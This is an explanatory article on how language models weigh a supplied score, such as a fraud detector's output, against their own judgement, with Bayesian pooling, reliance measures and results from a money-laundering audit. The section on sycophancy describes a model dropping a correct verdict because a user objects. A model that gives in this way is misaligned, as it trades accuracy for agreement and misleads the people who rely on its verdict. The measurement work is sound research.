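# How language models weigh a supplied score against their own judgement

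## What a supplied score is and what deferring to it means

A language model is a program that reads a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a reply. Developers often ask a model to judge a case that another system has already assessed, and include that system's score in the prompt with the evidence. A supplied score is a numeric prediction or rating, made by another system or a person, that the model reads before giving its own verdict. Researchers have begun to measure how closely the verdict follows the score, and whether it still does when the evidence supports a different verdict.

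Suppose a fraud detector (a statistical model trained on past transactions) gives a transaction record a score of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model receives a prompt that contains the record and the score and asks for one of two answers, flag or clear. It flags the transaction. An experimenter then sends the same prompt again, changing only the score, to 0.10, and the model clears the transaction. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this switch on Bitcoin transactions in an audit of a pipeline for detecting money laundering.

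The transaction did not change, so one of the two verdicts must be wrong. It is less clear whether the model was wrong to follow the score. The Bitcoin records consisted of anonymous features, and Chaughule and colleagues point out that following a good detector is not irrational when the rest of the prompt is unreadable.

### How scores reach the prompt

In fraud work, the score usually exists before the language model gets involved. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review, found that most published systems use language models selectively or in supporting roles around an existing fraud workflow. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, describe one such system for anti-money-laundering alerts. Each alert comes with the rule or model score that triggered it, the transactions in the period, the customer's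 profile, the bank's policies and notes on earlier cases. The language model uses this evidence to recommend dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. The score is one piece of the evidence, but it can also be the reason the language model receives the case.

By contrast, the agent in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), a language model that can call software tools, starts with only a case identifier. It has four tools, one of which returns a classifier's score and the five features that contributed most to it. The agent must consult at least two sources before it answers "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", so in principle it could reach a verdict without fetching the score. The evaluation covered only transactions that the classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8, the range the system's designers treated as needing further investigation, so it would have excluded the transaction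 at 0.90.

Ratings from earlier review rounds enter prompts less noticeably. Many companies use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or classifies something, often another model's output. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) models a workflow in which a judge rates a text from 0 to 5 and accepts it at 4.0 or above. Texts that score lower are revised and returned to a judge with a short block of metadata that gives the attempt number and the prior score. That score is always a failing one, because accepted texts never come back. It was also given to the previous draft, so its relevance to the new verdict is doubtful.

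Programmers who use language models to look for security holes often also give them the output of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao (2026) built one for *Trusting the Tool* that produces statements rather than numbers. For each sensitive operation in a function, it lists the safety checks that hold on every path to that operation. Such a report can contain a false assurance, which is a wrong claim that the code is safe, or a false alarm, which is a wrong claim that it is unsafe. The same terms apply to the transaction record, where a score of 0.10 is a false assurance if the transaction is laundering and a score of 0.90 is a false alarm if it is innocent.

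A supplied score can also come from a crowd of forecasters. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on questions about future events, some of them taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. In some set-ups, the model also receives the crowd's forecast for the question, which aggregates many people's estimates. The model may have no case file to compare with that forecast, only the question, perhaps some news articles, and what it learned in training.

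### Explaining a score and judging a case

If an analyst at the bank sends the language model the transaction record and its score of 0.90, but asks why the score is so high, the reply will agree with the detector, which in this case is what the analyst wanted.

Dou and Cao (2026) built a system for this request in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*. Their prompt reads, in part, "Tell me why the risk score is different from other similar transactions." The system retrieves up to ten similar past transactions whose scores differ from the target's by at least 0.2. It then uses SHAP values, a standard method of dividing a prediction among its inputs, to compare how much each feature contributed to each score. The language model writes up the comparison, and a separate program checks the text against the recorded evidence. The system does not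 assess whether the transaction was actually fraudulent, and Dou and Cao state that the check concerns consistency with the records, not business correctness.

Lenders have a legal reason to want such explanations. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), applicants whom a lender turns down have a right to know why in most jurisdictions, and the supervisor has an interest in whether the stated reason is the real one. An explanation that contradicted the score would be useless for that purpose, because the score led to the refusal.

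*Grounded but Misleading* (An, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement with the detector as a defect. The paper studies explanations of scam warnings and counts an explanation as a failure if it cites the detector's evidence but plays it down, for instance by describing a suspicious request as "routine account verification". This standard is fair for the paper's test, which kept only messages that the detector had correctly classified as scams. It would be a bad standard for messages the detector got wrong, because an explanation that preserved a scam warning on an innocent message would reflect the detector's output accurately but misdescribe the message.

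The stance of an answer is the side it takes, such as flag or clear, agree or disagree. A request to explain a score of 0.90 fixes the stance in advance, while a request to judge the case leaves it open, even if the two prompts differ only in their last line. Agreement with the score in an explanation task is therefore not evidence of undue trust, because the prompt asked the model to explain the score.

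Real prompts can make it hard to tell whether a model is deferring to a score or obeying an instruction. In the pipeline that Chaughule and colleagues audited, the developers asked the model for a verdict but also instructed it to match that verdict to a risk tier derived from the score. A model that follows the score under such a prompt is partly obeying the instruction, which is one reason to vary the instruction as well as the score.

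### Deference and over-reliance

A model's own judgement is the answer it gives to a case when the prompt shows no score. We can tell whether a supplied score changed the answer by comparing this judgement with the model's answer to the same case when the score is shown. The model defers when its answer moves towards the supplied score, whether or not that score is right. The ground truth is the correct answer, which the experimenter knows but the model does not.

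Here is how the definitions sort the possible outcomes when the prompt contains a score of 0.90.

| Own judgement | Verdict with 0.90 | Ground truth | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Flag | Fraud | Deference corrected an error |
| Clear | Flag | Innocent | Deference introduced an error |
| Clear | Clear | Fraud or innocent | The model held its stance |
| Flag | Flag | Fraud or innocent | Agreement, with no movement to observe |

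The last row is easy to misread. A model that agrees with a detector nearly all the time may be deferring to it, or may be reaching the same conclusion from the same evidence, and the agreement rate can't show which.

Over-reliance means deferring to a score more than its reliability justifies. It describes how a model treats many cases, so a single bad outcome does not establish it. Suppose a detector is right 95 times in 100, the model alone is right 60 times in 100, and nothing in the prompts distinguishes the detector's five mistakes from its successes. A model that always follows the detector will make five errors, but none of them shows over-reliance, because the model had no better policy available. The evidence for over-reliance is much stronger when the prompt contains facts that settle the case and the model follows a score that contradicts them.

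### Findings about people

Most of the vocabulary in this research comes from experiments on people. Liu and Gao explicitly say that a language model reading a tool's output is in the same position as a person using an automated aid.

Researchers studying human error in aviation were the first to describe automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong directive without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it.

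In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students performed a simulated flight task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Those students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students who had it missed 2.44 of them on average, against 0.18 for the students without it. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 or 82% on average when it was 94%. Even with these errors, the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses in 100 events against 83.68.

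The same pattern appears in medicine, where the stakes are higher. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers simulated the AI system and made it err on 12 of the last 40 images, so these figures reflect trust in a supposed AI system and can't be used as estimates of error rates in a clinic.

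Skitka's omission errors occurred when an automated aid gave no alert, whereas a score of 0.10 in the prompt gives a language model a positive reason to clear the transaction. "False assurance" therefore describes the danger better than "omission".

Anchoring concerns numbers that carry no information. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

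An anchor, in this sense, is a number that carries no information about the case but may still shift the answer. Any movement towards it is a mistake, which makes anchoring easier to identify than over-reliance on a detector, where some movement is usually right. An anchor and an informative score can look identical in a prompt. A prior score of 2.1 is informative if a competent judge gave it to the same text, but it is an anchor if an experimenter drew it at random, as Kapetanovic and colleagues did. They also acknowledge research in which earlier scores helped human raters calibrate their own.

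People trust algorithms more in some situations than in others. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term algorithm aversion in 2015 after finding that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described the opposite effect, algorithm appreciation, in which people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than another person. The findings are compatible because much depends on whether people have seen the algorithm fail. A language model given a bare score of 0.90 in its prompt has no record of the scorer's past mistakes to judge it by.

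### Sycophancy and knowledge conflict

Two better-known tendencies of language models resemble deference to a score. The first is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's views. In the transaction case, the model would clear the record, the user would object that it looks like fraud, and the model would change its verdict. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tests for this by replaying a question and an answer the model has already committed to, adding one scripted line from the user, and comparing the result with a copy that lacks the line. The pressure in sycophancy comes from the user after the model has answered, whereas a detector's score typically comes from a third party before the answer, and the user need not have expressed any view about the score.

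The two can coincide, as when a user writes that the detector is right and asks the model to confirm. They also share a measurement problem. Huang and Zhang object that simply counting changed answers doesn't distinguish a model that corrects itself from one that gives in. The objection also applies to scores, where a changed verdict may belong in either of the first two rows of the table above.

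Knowledge conflict is a clash between text in the prompt and what the model learned in training. A typical test gives the model a document that contradicts a fact it can otherwise state correctly, and checks which version appears in the answer. The opening case is different because no model has memorised whether a particular bank transfer was fraudulent. The conflict there is between two parts of the same prompt, the record and the score. The model can read and weigh the record, but it has no reasoning to inspect for the score unless the prompt also includes the features behind it. Crowd forecasts are closer to knowledge conflict, because a model's own estimate of, say, an election result depends heavily on what it learned in training.

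## How much weight a score deserves, and how to measure the weight it gets

Whether a model relies too heavily on a supplied score depends on how far the score should have shifted the model's judgement. Probability theory gives the exact size of that shift if the score and the model's own judgement are both probabilities and a few other conditions hold.

Take the transaction with a score of 0.90 again, and suppose the model puts the probability of fraud at 0.20 when it sees only the record. Call the score s and the own judgement j. The calculation also needs the base rate b, which is the share of all such transactions that are fraudulent. The best combined probability, p, then follows from this equation:

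logit(p) = logit(s) + logit(j) − logit(b)

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9, and 0.20 to odds of 0.25. Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying odds, which is easier to do by hand.

At a base rate of 50%, the prior odds are 1, so dividing by them changes nothing. The combined odds are 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, so p is 2.25 / 3.25, or about 0.69. At a base rate of 10%, the prior odds are 1/9, and dividing by them gives combined odds of 2.25 × 9 = 20.25, so p is about 0.95.

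The answer of 0.95 is higher than both of the numbers that went into it because the reader's own judgement supports the score. If only one transaction in ten is fraudulent, a reader who arrives at 0.20 has found something in the record that doubles the probability of fraud. At a base rate of 50%, the same 0.20 is evidence against fraud and pulls the answer down. At a base rate of 20% it is no evidence either way, and p stays at 0.90.

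Both s and j include the base rate, so adding their logits without the subtraction would count it twice. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) also points this out.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the rule and lists its assumptions. Both numbers must be calibrated, which for the detector means that 90% of the transactions with a score of 0.90 are fraudulent. Both must start from the same base rate. The evidence behind them must also be independent given the truth, which means that fraudulent transactions that fool the detector are no more likely than other fraudulent transactions to fool the model, and the same holds for innocent ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) applies the same Bayesian standard to questions with more than two possible answers.

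### Shared evidence and overconfident scores

The independence condition is the hardest to meet, because the detector and the model often use the same record. Tammet and colleagues give an example in which the base rate is 50% and two sources each report 0.80. If the sources used different evidence, their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, and the combined probability is 0.94. If they used the same evidence, the combined probability is still 0.80, because their agreement adds no information.

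If a large transfer to a new account raises both the detector's score and the model's own estimate, adding their logits counts that transfer twice. If the detector has already made full use of everything the model can read, the model's judgement adds no information and the best answer is the score, whatever j is. With partial overlap, the right answer depends on how much information the two share, which can't be worked out from s and j alone. Tammet and colleagues note that subtracting the base rate removes only the duplicated prior, and that shared data or correlated errors must be modelled separately.

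The overlap can also arise inside a pipeline. In the pipeline that Chaughule and colleagues audited, a language model saw the scores before it gathered evidence for the judge, and its choice of what to look up partly reflected the scores. A judge that reads such evidence alongside the score receives some of the same information twice.

Overconfidence changes the answer too. Tammet and colleagues consider a source that reports log-odds twice as large as its evidence justifies, so it reports odds of 16 when the evidence supports odds of 4. At a base rate of 50%, a score of 0.90 from such a detector supports odds of only 3, or a probability of 0.75. Combining this with the model's own judgement of 0.20 gives odds of 0.75, or a probability of about 0.43. The model should then lean towards clearing the transaction, whereas a calibrated score of 0.90 would have justified flagging it.

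### Why following a score is not in itself an error

In most tests the model gives a verdict instead of a probability, so it helps to restate the argument in counts. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the score points to the right answer 90 times, the model alone is right 80 times, and their errors are independent.

| | Model alone right | Model alone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score right | 72 | 18 |
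| Score wrong | 8 | 2 |

Out of 100 cases, a model that always follows the score gets 90 right, and one that always uses its own judgement gets 80. A model that followed whichever was right in each case would get 98, because both are wrong in the other two.

The model's policy corrected 18 errors but also replaced eight correct answers with wrong ones. An experimenter who examined only those eight cases, in the bottom left of the table, would see what looks like a serious fault.

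*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance for people who receive advice from AI systems, and its definitions also apply to a model that receives a score. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the decision-maker follows the advice. The appropriate level is that of a rational decision-maker with the same information, and anything above it is over-reliance.

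In the example, the score and the model disagree in 26 cases, and the score is right in 18 of them (69%). If nothing in the prompts distinguishes those 18 from the other eight, a rational reader follows the score in all 26, so the appropriate level of reliance is 100%. If the records contain facts that settle each case, a rational reader follows the score only in the 18 cases where it is right. A model that always follows the score gets eight cases wrong in both situations, but it over-relies on the score only when the prompt contains the information needed to avoid those errors.

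The appropriate reliance level doesn't guarantee a good result either. A model that followed the score in 18 of the 26 disagreements, but picked those 18 at random, would get about 87 cases right on average, fewer than if it had always followed. Guo and colleagues therefore separate the loss from relying too much or too little from the loss from relying in the wrong cases. They measure both by payoff, since the reliance level can be far from ideal without lowering the payoff. For example, if the detector and the model were each right in 80 cases, always following the score and always ignoring it would both get 80 cases right.

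Many studies of people use a simpler standard, under which people should follow correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this the traditional view. By that standard, the eight errors are over-reliance even when no better policy was available. Guo and colleagues object that the standard produces contradictions. When people with an AI adviser do worse than the adviser would alone, they seem to rely on it too little, yet the traditional view often attributes most of the loss to wrong advice they accepted.

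The vocabulary is also inconsistent. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three naming schemes, one of which uses "beneficial over-reliance" for a person who drops a wrong answer for correct advice. A reader comparing papers should check which outcomes each one counts.

### Counting verdicts

Score injection is a test that changes only the score in the prompt and keeps the rest identical. It yields the simplest measure, the score effect:

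score effect = flag rate under a high score − flag rate under a low score

Suppose a model judges the same 40 transactions twice, once with a score of 0.90 and once with a score of 0.10. It flags 34 (85%) the first time and 10 (25%) the second, so the score effect is 60 percentage points. An effect of 100 points would mean that the score alone determined every verdict.

The measure needs no ground truth, so it is easy to use on real records, but without ground truth it can't separate justified deference from over-reliance. It is also a net figure. The 24 extra flags could come from 24 transactions that switched with the score, or from 27 that switched with it and three that switched against it. Testing only two score levels also can't show whether the flag rate climbs gradually or jumps at a threshold, so it helps to test intermediate scores, as Chaughule and colleagues did.

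Forced conflicts come closer to over-reliance. In a forced conflict, the supplied score contradicts evidence that settles the answer, and the measure is the share of such cases in which the wrong score wins:

wrong-score share = verdicts that match the wrong score / all forced conflicts

An experimenter might attach a score of 0.10 to 20 clear laundering cases and 0.90 to 20 clearly innocent ones. If the model clears 14 of the laundering cases and flags 6 of the innocent ones, its verdict matches the wrong score in 20 of 40 cases, or 50%. That rate is much higher for false assurances (70%) than for false alarms (30%). If the model misjudges 8 of the 40 cases when it sees no score, the score probably didn't cause all 20 errors.

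The equation for p shows why forced conflicts are informative even when nobody has told the model how good the detector is. Suppose the record justifies a fraud probability of 0.01 and the base rate is 50%. A calibrated, independent score of 0.90 then raises the probability only to about 0.08, and only a score above 0.99 would make fraud more likely than not. A model that flags the transaction because of the 0.90 has given the score more weight than even a trustworthy detector's score deserves. But such cases are unusually clear. Chaughule and colleagues say the ones they wrote test unambiguous evidence, and a model that passes may still rely too heavily on scores when the record is less clear.

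### Measuring movement in an estimate

Flag-or-clear verdicts at a threshold of one half cannot show whether a model averages the score with its own judgement or correctly multiplies the odds. With a score of 0.90, an own judgement of 0.20 and a base rate of 50%, averaging gives 0.55 and multiplying the odds gives 0.69, so both methods flag the transaction. Tammet and colleagues prove that the two results always fall on the same side of one half.

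If the model gives a number instead, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A model that first estimates 0.20, receives a score of 0.90 and then revises its estimate to 0.55 has moved 0.35 of the 0.70 between its first estimate and the score, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the model kept its first estimate, and a weight of 1 means that it adopted the score.

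A weight of advice can be judged too high or too low only by comparing it with the weight the benchmark would give for the same case. At a base rate of 50%, the correct answer of 0.69 corresponds to a weight of about 0.70. At a base rate of 10%, the correct answer of 0.95 corresponds to a weight of about 1.08, so a rational reader moves past the score. The benchmark therefore does not support treating 0.5 as a fair compromise and anything near 1 as excessive.

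The formula is also unreliable when the first estimate and the advice are close together. If the model starts at 0.88, sees 0.90 and finishes at 0.86, its weight of advice is −1. That looks like strong resistance to the advice, but the shift is probably just noise. When the first estimate equals the advice, the measure is undefined.

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, use a variant for a model that receives two predictions and must give one number. The weight on a prediction is the final answer's distance from the other prediction, divided by the sum of its distances from both. If a person predicts 40, an algorithm predicts 60 and the model answers 55, the algorithm's weight is 15 / (5 + 15) = 0.75. An answer of 70, which lies beyond both predictions, gives the same weight, 30 / (10 + 30) = 0.75. The variant compares the two predictions and leaves out the model's own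 judgement, so it cannot show how much the model deferred overall.

### Induced errors and blocked corrections

To find out whether a change in the model's answers did harm, the experimenter has to sort the cases by what the model would have answered without the score, because neither the score effect nor the weight of advice shows harm.

An induced error is a case in which the model's own judgement was right and a wrong score turned it into the wrong answer:

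induced-error rate = correct judgements overturned by a wrong score / correct judgements tested with a wrong score

If the model judges 80 cases correctly without a score, and gets 12 of them wrong when it sees a score that points the wrong way, the rate of induced errors is 15%. The rate would be lower if the denominator also included cases the model got wrong without a score. Kapetanovic and colleagues counted 17 induced errors in their study of LLM judges, which is 10.18% of the 167 cases the judge had first got right but 7.76% of all 219 cases.

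A blocked correction concerns an earlier mistake. Someone has misjudged a text, a fresh judge would have put it right, and the sight of the old rating prevents this. The measure is a difference between two rates:

blocked corrections = correction rate with the old rating hidden − correction rate with it shown

If a judge corrects 15 of 50 misjudged texts when the old rating is hidden and 9 when it is shown, showing the rating lowers the correction rate by 12 percentage points, from 30% to 18%. Kapetanovic and colleagues report a drop from 21.62% to 11.26%, but caution that the prompts with the old label also differed in the rest of their metadata, so the label alone may not explain the whole drop.

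These two measures count only harm, so a model could do perfectly on them by ignoring every supplied score. They need to be paired with a measure of benefit, as in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of people given AI advice. It measures the share of errors that people corrected when the advice was good, and the share of correct answers that they kept when the advice was bad. In the 100-case example, always following the score corrects all 18 errors that good advice could correct but keeps none of the 8 correct answers that bad advice put at risk. Always ignoring it corrects none of the 18 and keeps all 8.

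Counting beneficial changes as well as harmful ones matters most when someone tests a remedy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports changes from wrong to correct separately from changes from correct to wrong, and shows that pruning a model (removing some of its internal components) reduced both in nearly every condition. Counting only the harmful changes would have made the pruned model look better calibrated, when it had mostly become less likely to change its answers.

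### Comparing false claims with true ones

Adding any note or number to a prompt can change the answer, for instance by drawing attention to one part of the evidence. Liu and Gao designed a measure that removes this effect by comparing a false claim with a true claim about the same operation in the code, so that only the truth of the claim varies. They compute two shifts:

assurance shift = share of "safe" verdicts after a false assurance − share of "safe" verdicts after a true note, on vulnerable code

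alarm shift = share of "vulnerable" verdicts after a false alarm − share of "vulnerable" verdicts after a true note, on repaired code

Each shift is positive when the false claim moves verdicts towards it and negative when it moves them away. The asymmetry is the assurance shift minus the alarm shift. Suppose a model calls 10 of 50 vulnerable functions safe after true notes and 18 safe after false assurances, for an assurance shift of +0.16. On 50 repaired functions, it gives 15 "vulnerable" verdicts after true notes and 12 after false alarms, for an alarm shift of −0.06. The asymmetry is +0.22, so the model follows false assurances more than false alarms. A model that had only become more or less cautious would show no such difference on average.

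The measure also applies to bare scores. For a fraudulent transaction, 0.10 is the false claim and 0.90 the true one, and for an innocent transaction the reverse holds. If every call returns a verdict, the assurance shift is the score effect on the fraudulent cases, and the alarm shift is the score effect on the innocent ones. An experimenter who knows which transactions are fraudulent can therefore measure both shifts with an ordinary score injection by reporting the two groups separately.

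### What can distort the results

A false alarm can barely raise the flag rate of a model that already flags nearly everything. If a model flags 95% of innocent transactions when it sees no score, a score of 0.90 can raise that rate by at most 5 points, so the model will seem to resist false alarms even though it produces many itself. At the other extreme, one model in Chaughule and colleagues' audit had a score effect of zero on Bitcoin transactions under one of the two prompts because it never flagged any of them. Measuring the two directions separately only partly solves this problem. Liu and Gao acknowledge that the size of the asymmetry they measured still depends on how far a model's leaning allows its answers to move in each direction. Reports of score effects should always include the flag rate without a score.

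Another difficulty is that many prompts include a score without indicating how reliable it is. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experiment can attribute poor performance to bias only if it gave participants enough information to work out the best response. In their example, someone who takes an umbrella after seeing a forecast should be judged on whether that was the best choice given the forecast, not on whether it rained. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

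The same argument applies to language models. A bare 0.90 might come from an excellent detector or a useless one, and two models with different estimates of the detector's quality will defer to different degrees without either reasoning badly. An experiment that supplies only a bare score can still measure deference. To call that deference over-reliance, the experimenter must either state the score's track record (and how serious each kind of error is, if they differ) or use forced conflicts, where no plausible track record would justify following the score.

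A model told to follow a score can produce the same numbers as a model that trusts it, as with the prompt that told the model to match its verdict to a risk tier. Chaughule and colleagues therefore repeated every case with a neutral prompt that described the score as an uncertain estimate. For some models, the new wording removed most of the effect.

Finally, models often answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, and setting the temperature to zero, which is meant to remove randomness, does not fully prevent this. Chaughule and colleagues give an example from RiskTagger, a published system in which a language model grades how suspicious cryptocurrency addresses look. They ran its code with a small local model on 40 addresses. Adding high-risk tags to the input changed the grades of 21 addresses, but rerunning identical inputs also changed 21 grades, so the first result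 is not good evidence that the model deferred to the tags.

Random variation is an especially serious problem when measuring induced errors. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each case correctly on any run. It gets about 80 of 100 cases right on the first run. If the experimenter keeps those 80 and runs the same prompt again, the model will get about 16 of them wrong, an apparent induced-error rate of 20% even though the prompt contained no score. This is regression to the mean, since some of the 80 were right by luck the first time. Liu and Gao rejected one of their own explanations for this reason, after finding that irrelevant changes to the prompt changed answers at similar rates.

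### A minimal test

A small experiment can avoid most of these problems. It needs cases where the truth is known and the model can read the evidence, say 40 laundering cases and 40 innocent ones. The experimenter gives the model each case in three versions that differ only in the score.

| Ground truth | No score | Score of 0.10 | Score of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering | Own judgement | False assurance | Correct score |
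| Innocent | Own judgement | Correct score | False alarm |

The experimenter should fix the evidence before any score enters the pipeline, so that the search for evidence can't leak the score. Each call should be a separate conversation, since a model that saw the cases in sequence could detect that half the scores were wrong. The experimenter should ask for a probability as well as a verdict, in order to compute the weight of advice and compare it with the benchmark.

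Testing the model without a score measures its own judgement and also shows which score changes its answers. Suppose the model flags 95% of the laundering cases when given a score of 0.90 and 40% when given 0.10. If it flags 90% without a score, nearly all of the difference comes from the falsely low score, which makes the model miss cases it would have caught. If it flags only 45% without a score, nearly all of the difference comes from the correct high score, so the score is mostly helping.

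Every version needs repeated samples. Chaughule and colleagues used five per condition in their score-injection tests. Five further samples without a score control for random variation. The experimenter uses one no-score set to identify the cases the model gets right on its own, and the other to count how many of those it gets wrong anyway. With 80 cases, this comes to 1,600 calls. The experimenter should count replies without a valid verdict separately, because a model that fails to answer under either score has a score effect of zero, the same as a model that ignores the score. This happened to two models when Chaughule and colleagues shortened the context until it cut off the instructions.

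The confidence intervals should reflect the number of cases, not the number of calls, because repeated answers to the same case are not independent evidence about how the model treats scores in general. Suppose the model flags half of the 40 laundering cases and gives the same answer all five times it is asked about a case. Treating the 200 calls as independent gives a 95% interval of about 7 percentage points on either side, but the interval based on 40 cases is about 15 points on either side. Chaughule and colleagues avoid this error by averaging the samples within each case and then bootstrapping over cases. They draw a new set of cases at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, recalculate the result, and repeat this many times to see how much the result varies. Liu and Gao resample pairs of functions 2,000 times for the same purpose, using the same resampled pairs for every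 model because all the models judged the same code.

Half of the supplied scores in this design are wrong, far more than a useful detector would produce, so the raw accuracy must be reweighted by the detector's accuracy to predict performance in practice. Suppose the model is right in 80% of cases without a score, 97% with a correct score and 30% with a wrong one. If the detector is right 90% of the time, the model's expected accuracy with the score is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 30, or about 90%, so showing the score is worthwhile despite the many errors it causes. If the detector is right only 70% of the time, expected accuracy is about 77%, and the model would do better without the score. The break-even point is a detector that is right about 75% of the time. It would be higher if the detector's real mistakes fell mostly on cases that the model also finds hard, because the model would then resist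 wrong scores less often than it did in the test.

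## Experiments that change only the risk score

In their money-laundering audit, Chaughule and colleagues ran a test close to the minimal one just described. The pipeline they audited combines several models and fixed rules, but for this test they isolated the judge, the language model that gives the verdict, and changed only the score in its prompt.

The judge read 76 bundles of evidence. For 24 of them, an invented policy determined the right answer. Another 28 covered 14 known methods of laundering money, called typologies, with one violating case and one compliant case for each. The two cases differed only in the decisive facts, and both came with real regulatory clauses quoted word for word. The remaining 24 were Bitcoin transactions with anonymous features.

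The judge received each bundle with a score of 0.10 and with a score of 0.90. Four open models were used as the judge: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 14 billion. (Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and models with more of them are usually more capable.) Each model was tested with both the pipeline prompt, which instructed it to match a risk tier, and the neutral prompt, which described the score as uncertain. With five samples per condition, there were 6,080 calls in total.

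The table gives the score effect in percentage points.

| Cases and prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented policy, pipeline prompt | 100 | 0 | 81 | 0 |
| Invented policy, neutral prompt | 43 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| Typologies, pipeline prompt | 96 | 15 | 86 | 42 |
| Typologies, neutral prompt | 48 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Bitcoin, pipeline prompt | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
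| Bitcoin, neutral prompt | 57 | 100 | 13 | 0 |

The pipeline itself used Llama 8B with the pipeline prompt, and that combination almost always followed the score. The two larger models did much better under the same prompt when they could read the evidence, but on the Bitcoin records they also always followed the score. Small differences in the table, such as 5 points against 10, mean little with so few cases in each group. The confidence intervals are available only on request.

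Half the calls on the typology cases also forced a conflict by giving a violating case a score of 0.10 or a compliant case a score of 0.90. Llama 8B's verdict matched the wrong score in 96% of those calls, Qwen 14B's in 42% and Llama 70B's in 16%.

These shares are nearly identical to the score effects on the same cases (96, 42 and 15 points). When a test has equal numbers of violating and compliant cases, this share equals the score effect plus the model's error rate when the score is correct. That error rate was therefore about 1% for Llama 70B and close to zero for the other two models.

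Suppose a bank paired these judges with a detector that is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes at random. On cases as clear as these, Llama 8B would also be right about 90% of the time, so it would add almost nothing. Llama 70B would be right about 97% of the time, because it would catch most of the detector's mistakes.

Llama 8B could recognise the violations, since it flagged every violating case in a related run without the score. With a score of 0.10, it must have cleared more than 90% of them, because otherwise its wrong-score share could not have reached 96%. Nearly all of these wrong clearances were induced errors.

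### Obedience, trust and unreadable records

The models deferred to the score partly because the pipeline prompt told them to. On the typologies, switching to the neutral prompt cut Qwen 7B's score effect from 86 points to 9, so most of that effect was probably compliance with the instruction. Llama 8B's effect only halved, from 96 to 48. The neutral prompt didn't require it to follow the score, and the facts were enough to decide each case, so the remaining 48 points are good evidence of over-reliance.

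The neutral prompt is the cleaner test, but it isn't entirely neutral, because calling the score uncertain encourages the model to give it less weight. A bare score with no description might have had a larger effect. The change of wording also didn't always reduce deference. On the invented policy, the score's effect on Llama 70B rose from 0 to 12 points.

The Bitcoin results need to be interpreted differently because the records were unreadable. When Chaughule and colleagues removed the score line from these prompts, Llama 8B flagged 89% of the illicit transactions and 87% of the licit ones, while Qwen 14B flagged 33% and 30%. Neither model's own judgement usefully distinguished the two groups. The pipeline's detector did, with an AUC of 0.87, meaning it scores a randomly chosen illicit transaction above a randomly chosen licit one 87% of the time.

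If a reader's own judgement is the same for illicit and licit transactions, it adds nothing to the Bayesian calculation, and the best available answer is the score itself, provided the score is calibrated. A reader who follows the score, flagging every transaction at 0.90 and clearing every one at 0.10, would produce a score effect of 100 points.

This makes Llama 70B's results under the neutral prompt look sensible. It followed the score completely on the Bitcoin records but moved by only 5 points on the typologies, where the facts were readable. Llama 8B moved by 57 points on the Bitcoin records and 48 on the typologies, so the score influenced it nearly as much when the evidence settled the case as when the evidence was unreadable. Qwen 14B's zero on the Bitcoin records doesn't show good judgement either, because it never flagged any of them.

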